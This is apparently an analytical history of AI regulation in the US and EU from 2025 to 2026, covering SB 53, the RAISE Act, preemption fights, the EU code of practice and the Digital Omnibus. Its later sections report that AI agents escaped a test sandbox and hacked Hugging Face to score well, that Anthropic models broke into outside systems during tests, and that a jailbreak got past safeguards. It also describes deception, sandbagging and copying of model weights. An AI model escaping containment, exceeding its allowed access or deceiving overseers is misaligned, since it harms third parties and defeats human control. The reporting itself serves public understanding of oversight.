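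Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee changed sides twice. She had opposed the moratorium, partly because her state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she agreed with Cruz to cut it to five years and to exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses (Andrews, for the privacy association IAPP). The exemption did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and child-safety groups warned that companies would use this phrase in court to challenge the laws the exemption was meant to protect. Blackburn withdrew the next day. She explained that the clause could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

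Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz had given up and voted with the majority. The Republicans had 53 seats, so four defectors would have been enough to remove the clause if every Democrat opposed it. Blackburn, Hawley and Susan Collins of Maine were three, and Axios (2025) reported that other Republicans wanted to protect their states' AI laws or broadband grants.

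Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that Cruz blamed China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but did not mention the Republican governors. Cruz's own state, Texas, had enacted more AI laws that year than any other on CCIA's list.

Child safety influenced the vote more than the fear of extinction did. Blackburn abandoned the compromise over child safety, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the Senate had refused to "sell out our kids". Cantwell talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. According to The Markup (2025), the Republican dissenters' arguments were about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. The fear of uncontrollable AI had some influence. Amodei wrote about it, Bannon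 had long worried about machines that surpass people, and Greene said nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. But the compromise, which did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk, might have passed if its exemption for children had been watertight.

### California's SB 53

Eight days after the vote, Scott Wiener amended SB 53, until then a modest bill on whistleblowers and public computing, to regulate frontier models. He drew on a report that Newsom had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The report, led by Fei-Fei Li and two other academics, recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Li had opposed SB 1047, but her report helped Wiener pass the successor bill. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

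The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

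- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The last item puts loss of control into an American statute on AI companies, with no need for a human criminal.

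A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, protects unreleased model weights, and handles the danger that a model used inside the company might evade oversight. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played in them. It must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. SB 53 directly covers models that never leave the laboratory, which the AI Act has difficulty regulating.

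Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must report a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, even if no one is harmed, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Other losses of control count only if someone dies or is injured. The law also protects employees responsible for safety if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

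Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation that caused harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or about $11 million if that cost was $110 million. SB 53 also lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable, so the state can punish a developer for breaking its own framework or lying about it, but not for writing a weak one.

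### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, sponsored by Alex Bores in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the state Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. By then, an industry super PAC had chosen Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target.

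| | SB 53 | RAISE as passed in June | RAISE as agreed in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test for the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on training computation | Revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
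| Takes effect | January 2026 | 90 days after signature | January 2027 |

The agreement also created an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report on them each year. For frontier developers, the feared patchwork of state laws was at this point two similar laws. Their different reporting deadlines are a nuisance, but a company can meet both by reporting within 72 hours. Requirements could conflict if more states wrote laws without copying each other.

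### A call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, between the signings of the two laws, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that went far beyond either of them. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably. The preamble listed human extinction among the dangers, after economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as they had the extinction statement in 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who were near the top of the 2023 list, did not. The names near the top this time included public figures such as Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

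The institute wanted to show that opposition to superintelligence extended beyond computer scientists and crossed party lines, so it published a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The wording invited agreement, since few people favour unsafe machines. The statement did not explain how a government would recognise superintelligence before it was built, who would judge the consensus, or how the United States would make China comply with a ban. The statement had little visible effect on legislation that autumn. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced their bill on advanced AI weeks earlier, and Republican leaders in the House were about to try again to override state AI laws.

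### Order 14365

In November they considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to the Center for American Progress report *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Hawley and Greene objected again, joined by Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. DeSantis called the idea "a subsidy to Big Tech". Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* quotes Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, admitting in early December that the defence bill was not the "best place" for preemption.

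Trump then acted without Congress. His order of 11 December, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. As far as federal law allowed, states with such laws would lose access to "non-deployment" funds, the money left over from a federal broadband programme after the networks were paid for. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

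In the order, Trump complained mostly about ideology and cost. He singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false answers. He did not mention SB 53 by name, but two provisions could affect it because it consists largely of disclosure and reporting requirements. The Commerce Department had to look for state laws whose disclosure rules might violate the First Amendment, and the Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state ones. The order's legislative plan exempted state laws on child safety, data centres and governments' own use of AI, but not laws on catastrophic risk.

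An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force needed grounds that a court would accept. It became harder to argue that a state was illegally regulating interstate commerce in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of the pigs. The First Amendment was more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on it to block parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and disinformation. Judges might treat a requirement to describe AI safety tests differently, because such descriptions are more factual.

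The threat of a lawsuit can also influence a state without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had decided, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC said the new version had lost important safety and testing requirements. But Colorado's governor had doubted the original law since he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it, so the lawsuits may only have hastened the change. In New York, Hochul still signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after Trump's order.

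### The framework of March 2026

Supporters of preemption still needed Congress to act. In January 2026 a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, asked for a limited period of preemption while legislators worked on a lasting national framework (*Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). On 20 March the White House published the legislative proposals that Trump's order had called for. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets no time limit and recommends that Congress bar states from regulating AI development at all, on the grounds that development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. States would also be barred from penalising developers for what third parties unlawfully do with their models, a protection that opponents of SB 1047 had wanted.

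SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate development, so a statute like this would probably override their most important provisions. The administration proposed no federal duty to replace them and asked Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI. Its only recommendation on frontier models was that national security agencies should have enough technical capacity to understand them and should plan for possible dangers, in consultation with developers. Those agencies have the relevant expertise, but Biden's order had required developers to tell the government what they were training, and under this plan disclosure would be voluntary.

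The first of the framework's seven chapters is about protecting children, and the framework would let states keep their general child-protection laws. Blackburn had said in July 2025 that Congress should not block the states until it had passed federal protections for children and privacy. She released her own draft, the "Trump America AI Act", two days before the White House published its framework. The law firm Alston & Bird found that her draft generally matched the administration's priorities but differed on copyright, developers' liability and repealing Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post.

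## Brussels, August 2024 to July 2026: the code of practice and the push to loosen the rules

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 55 required providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act left it to a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025, to specify which risks they had to test for and who should do the testing. While experts wrote the code, European politicians became more worried about the continent's weak economy than about AI, and some who had voted for the Act began to talk about postponing it.

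### Three drafts and a final text

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Matthias Samwald, who studies AI at the Medical University of Vienna, led the group on assessing systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce it, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, led the group on how companies should manage it. Bengio, who had signed letters and testified to senators in 2023, was now helping to write a document that companies would use to show they complied with the AI Act.

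He could not decide the code's contents alone. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, counted nearly 1,000 participants in the drafting, including model providers, civil society groups and academics. The Commission and national governments also had to approve the result.

The first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks. Four were close to those in the final code, and the other two were the automation of AI research and large-scale discrimination. The second draft included key performance indicators to measure whether companies were keeping their commitments. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, replaced the indicators with tighter reporting. It contained two commitments for all providers and 16 more for those whose models posed systemic risk.

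The third draft also moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that narrowing a law through a voluntary code was dangerous and undemocratic. The drafters could point to the Act's definition of systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities. Biased hiring software does not need an advanced model, and the Act's rules on high-risk uses already covered it. That argument became less convincing in 2026, when the EU postponed those rules.

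The final code, published on 10 July 2025, was a compromise. Signatories have to consider a wide range of risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic. But there are only four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess. Automated AI research remained in the code as a possible cause of loss of control, one of those four risks.

### The four compulsory risks

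The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code, gives them as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model makes attacks or accidents significantly easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on power grids.
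- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

The Act mentions problems of control and self-replication only in a recital, but the code requires signatories to test for them. The code lists deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals and "power-seeking behaviour" as possible sources of a loss of control. These are close to the dangers Bostrom described in 2014.

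### Tiers, evaluators and incident reports

A signatory starts by writing a framework for managing systemic risk and giving the AI Office an unredacted copy. For each of the four risks, the framework must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. A company might set one tier at helping a novice make a known pathogen and a higher tier at helping an expert make a new one. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached.

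Before releasing a model, the company works out how each risk might cause harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible and must guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, a significant constraint when a rival may release a new model the same month.

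The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for mistakes in its tests. If the risk is too high, the company must not proceed until further measures have made it acceptable. California's SB 1047 would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models. The similar rule in the European code met much less opposition, probably mainly because the company defines what is acceptable. It has to justify that decision to the AI Office, but the code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

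Outside evaluation was one of the most disputed parts of the code. Article 55 does not mention it. Under the code, qualified evaluators with no financial dependence on the company must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one that has already passed. The company is also exempt if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. After release, independent researchers get free access to the model, and the company usually may not delay their findings by more than 30 working days.

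The code's security rules require companies to protect their models against outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced hackers with several months and €1 million to spend. Companies must also run models in isolated environments, because the code treats the model itself as a possible "insider threat" that might copy its own weights or sabotage the company's work.

The AI Office receives a report on the model by the day the model is released, or up to 15 working days later if the company sends an interim version. The office is therefore not guaranteed any time to read the full report before the public can use the model.

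If a model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for an initial report depends on the result:

| Result | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

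The five-day category partly fills the gap the Act leaves for escapes that harm nobody. But under the code, the Act's definitions, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prevail over the code's own. A company whose model had escaped harmlessly could therefore argue that it had nothing to report.

The chairs called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but doubted that the Commission could enforce it. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and its recruiters to fly to California to find them. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission raised it. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, thought the chapter might influence what people expect of frontier developers worldwide.

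### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023, also signed. Many of the smaller signatories have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter requires little of them. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

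Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act regardless. Those that don't sign have to prove compliance in some other way, while signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. This gave companies a reason to sign even if they disliked the code. Google signed while complaining that the Act and the code might slow European AI development and expose trade secrets.

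Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. Signing the safety chapter was consistent with Musk's earlier support for SB 1047. xAI also had a commercial interest in avoiding strict copyright rules, since it trains its models on enormous quantities of text.

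Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced on 18 July that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He named no particular measure, but some fit that description. The code calls for outside evaluators, which the Act does not require. It also requires signatories to assess risks throughout development, whereas the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. The drafters could reply that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and that work on making a model safe has to begin before its release.

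As a publisher of open weights, Meta also had a particular problem with the code. Signatories' safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them by further training, which is much harder to ensure once anyone can download the model. Meta may have been right that the code suited its competitors better, but the difficulty of controlling an open model doesn't make it less dangerous.

### Complaints from both sides

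Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl objected in April 2025 to model providers' privileged access to the drafting. Providers attended separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants were limited to written comments and very large online meetings. The drafters had a practical reason to meet providers separately, because only the providers knew how they tested their models. But the providers also had the most to gain from weak wording, and civil society groups could not answer arguments they had not heard. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, called the final code weakened and blamed the influence of large American companies.

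The changes between drafts give these critics some support. Later drafts dropped the indicators and removed discrimination from the compulsory risks. But they kept outside evaluation, which Google had publicly criticised, and kept loss of control as a compulsory risk. The providers seem to have been more successful at reducing the number and detail of their obligations than at changing which catastrophes they had to consider.

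### The turn to competitiveness

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that Ursula von der Leyen had commissioned. He warned that Europe was falling behind in the technologies that would drive growth, and said that about 70% of important AI models since 2017 had come from the United States. Most of his remedies concerned investment, energy and the single market. But he also criticised laws that prescribe companies' conduct to prevent harm that may never happen, giving the AI Act's compute threshold for general-purpose models as his example.

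Draghi made it respectable in Brussels to treat digital regulation as an economic problem. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw its proposal for an AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped people who sued over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the harmful result. Without such help, someone rejected for a job by an algorithm may find it almost impossible to prove why.

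Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the directive in Parliament, accused the Commission of giving in to industry lobbying. The announcement came on the same day as J.D. Vance's speech in Paris, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that it was a response to American pressure. Her denial is plausible, since the directive had been stuck since 2022. Victims still have the EU's revised law on defective products, which covers software and applies from December 2026. They can use it to claim compensation for injury and damaged property but not for discrimination.

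The United States did put pressure on the EU. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several governments to oppose the draft code. The Commission published the code less than three months later. In August Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory, though he was mostly angry about digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms and competition. The Commission insisted that its laws were not up for negotiation.

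On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked von der Leyen to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years, postponing both the high-risk rules and those for general-purpose models. They argued that overlapping and unclear rules were preventing companies from using AI. Their case was stronger for the high-risk rules, because manufacturers were supposed to comply with them by following technical standards, and the standards bodies were far behind schedule.

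A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause. In September Draghi said that the code had clarified what model developers had to do, but that the EU should pause the high-risk stage until it understood the drawbacks. Two months later the Commission proposed roughly what he had asked for.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), dated 19 November, tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, with final deadlines in case the standards were never ready. Parliament preferred fixed dates and got them, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026). Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the negotiators had hoped to finish in April 2026 but disagreed about products already covered by their own safety laws. They eventually moved machinery out of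 the Act's main high-risk regime.

Marilena Raouna of Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, said the deal would reduce companies' costs and strengthen Europe's "digital sovereignty", according to CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The text entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

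The dates in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) show how selective the delay was:

| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
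| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | Unchanged |

The omnibus did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the compute threshold and the duties for models with systemic risk. In that chapter, it amended only Article 56. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by a formal legal act, which would have given the code "general validity" throughout the EU. What that would have meant for Meta is open to legal argument. The reason given in the omnibus is that such codes have limited legal effect and do not need formal approval.

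In one respect, the omnibus strengthened supervision of the leading AI companies. The AI Office is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also made the underlying model. Its staff can enter a company's European offices, copy documents and question employees about those systems. A company that obstructs them risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it does so. Companies also had reason to like the change, because it replaced up to 27 national regulators with one.

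### Why the duties on frontier models survived

Safety advocates kept everything they had won in the Act on systemic risk, while the Commission was looking for rules to relax. Loss of control appeared in a recital in 2024 and became a compulsory subject of testing in 2025, and the omnibus did not change that. Rules against biased hiring software and faulty credit scoring, which address harm people already suffer, will not apply until the end of 2027.

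The duties on frontier models affected only a few companies, most of them American, and nearly all had agreed to the code. The high-risk rules affected banks, hospitals, employers and manufacturers in every member state, which had far more influence with their governments. The missing standards also gave the Commission a respectable reason to delay the high-risk rules. It had no such excuse for the model rules, because Bengio and his colleagues had finished the code before those rules applied. The decision to delay only the high-risk rules therefore doesn't show that Brussels had come to fear extinction more than discrimination.

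Critics focused on present harms had warned for years that talk of hypothetical machines would draw attention away from current victims. The delay to the high-risk rules looks like what they feared, but there is little sign that such talk caused it. Draghi and the companies complained about cost and legal uncertainty, and none of them proposed the delay as a way to free officials to work on superintelligence. A present harm with identifiable victims could also still lead to a new ban. After users of xAI's Grok made large numbers of sexual images from photographs of real women and children, legislators took only months to add the ban on such images to a law meant to reduce regulation.

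Compensation proved the least durable concern. With the liability directive gone, the EU relies mainly on regulators to make AI companies careful, so the AI Office's staff and powers matter more. The omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the office, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, but gives no number. In May 2026 the Commission was still in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about access to their latest models, according to AI Law Wiki. Before 2 August, the Commission could not fine them for refusing.

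## Washington, April to October 2026: AI agents act without permission, executives ask for a slower pace, Trump answers "hoax"

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal body to regulate it. About six weeks later, White House officials asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to the company's newest model.

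Anthropic had announced that model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. The company said Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could write working attacks that exploited them. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair important systems before other developers had comparable models. Some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy, according to Newsmax's *White House, Anthropic Discuss Risks of AI* (2026), but Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and called it a "step up" from earlier systems.

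### Mythos and the banks

Some officials were worried before the announcement. About a week earlier, Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent company about security, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, *Wall Street Journal*, 2026) describes Vance as alarmed on a call with AI executives that April. He feared that local governments could not handle attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. Fourteen months earlier, he had told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety.

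On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of several of the largest US banks to the Treasury. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic (*Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, 2026). The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans, and in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using them. A judge blocked that instruction in March. Officials took Anthropic's claims about Mythos seriously even though the quarrel gave them good reason to dismiss them. Even David Sacks, who had accused the company of fear-mongering six months earlier, said its warning about hacking was "more on the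 real side".

Vance and Bessent feared misuse by hackers, so they could act on the warning without accepting any of Bostrom's or Bengio's arguments about loss of control. Sacks made this distinction in May, when he complained that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat".

Thirty-five House members from both parties went slightly further in a letter of 13 May, released by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026). They mostly wanted the government to help companies repair their software, but they also asked it to monitor sudden jumps in models' ability to contribute to AI research, including the development of their successors. That is close to recursive self-improvement, but the members did not mention extinction and said they worried that such jumps would make stolen models more dangerous and leave officials less time to react. Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to the House Homeland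 Security Committee in private on the same day. An attendee quoted in CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* said members of both parties were focused on keeping America's lead in computing power.

### A voluntary order, then a ban

By early May the White House was considering an executive order that might create formal oversight of the most advanced models. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to how the Food and Drug Administration approves new medicines. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, replied that this would "upend" the president's pro-growth policy. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who campaigns for stricter rules, thought it was a promising step.

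Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like parts of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, wrote that Trump had reportedly taken calls from Sacks, by then a former adviser, and other technology leaders. Under the draft, the government would have asked developers to let it examine their most capable models up to 90 days before release. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the version he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days.

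Under the White House's final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to the model before other trusted partners get it. Participation is voluntary, and a clause bars using the scheme to create a mandatory licence or approval. Unlike Biden's 2023 order, Trump's does not require companies to report their safety tests. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that deceived its developer but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

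Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, his administration forced a model off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, to the public on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, found a way around the safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they referred him to Bessent. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that officials contacted Anthropic the next day and gave it a 90-minute deadline. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. The ban therefore also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company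 withdrew both models altogether.

The government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Anthropic disputed that the fault was serious, and members of the House demanded an explanation, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. The department kept the option of reimposing them, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, a process Altman described as less than optimal.

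For nearly three weeks in June 2026, safety advocates had what they had long wanted, a government able to stop a dangerous release. The licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023 would have had published standards, but the June decision followed a phone call from a large investor to a minister. Neither Anthropic nor its competitors could predict what would trigger another such decision.

### The attack on Hugging Face

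Mythos and Fable had alarmed officials because of what people might do with them, but in July AI agents attacked a real company without being told to. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Its agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into the software platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, apparently to do well on the test. The testing organisation METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. It expected such attacks to become "more commonplace" as models improved, as Rowe (2026) reported in *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*.

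*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), published in the *Washington Examiner* on 23 July, described the first bill to follow the attack. Its sponsors, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, wanted developers to be able to shut down their models quickly. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, cited the attack to argue that the federal centre that tests AI models needed more resources. According to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*, dozens of progressive and public interest groups and academics asked Congress to investigate the attack.

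The groups blamed the attack on OpenAI's decisions about what to build and how to test it, not on a machine rebellion. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, points out that the company had deliberately left off safeguards that might have contained the agents, and calls the result a "foreseeable governance failure". Someone who fears superintelligence can see in the same attack what Bostrom predicted, a system that acquires resources nobody offered it in pursuit of a trivial goal. Both accounts fit what happened and support binding rules. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025, however, the attack was probably a "deviation", the mildest kind of loss of control, because OpenAI stopped the agents and the damage was limited.

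On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and other House members demanded details and were unhappy with the reply. In a follow-up letter released by Casar's office, they noted that the earliest break-in happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic had started reviewing its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The company most associated with safety had evidently not been looking closely enough, and other developers may have had similar incidents without knowing it.

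Trump said he was looking at controls on AI, and the White House said it was monitoring the situation. By early August this had angered people on both the right and the left. In Reuters' *Trump’s tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026), Bannon complained of "too cozy a relationship" between the companies and government staff, while Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, said Trump had been absent because he thought AI billionaires were on his side.

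Their complaint has some merit. Anthropic lost the use of two models in June over a flaw that Amazon's researchers found in testing, but the administration took no comparable step after OpenAI's agents attacked another company. OpenAI's president and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump committee, while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon. However, export controls restrict who may use a model, and would not have prevented an attack by agents inside OpenAI's own testing environment. The administration may have had no legal tool available, after arguing for 18 months against creating one.

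### From a resignation to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The calls to slow down began with people who worked on the models. In July, industry employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He said both companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. In remarks quoted in CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*, he said that at the current rate of progress there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future". He gave up unvested shares, so it is difficult to accuse him of talking up the company's value. Giving them up is good evidence that he was sincere, but little evidence that his forecast was right.

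Two days later Josh Hawley opened a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Hawley called the company's decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. An Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, described both senators as worried about existential risk and suggested that lawmakers were responding partly to Coxon.

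On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", a 3,800-word essay. His two main reasons for slowing down were AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Andreessen had complained in 2023 that people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. Amodei's prediction has a date, but because he wrote "could be capable", it would not be disproved if no such attack happened.

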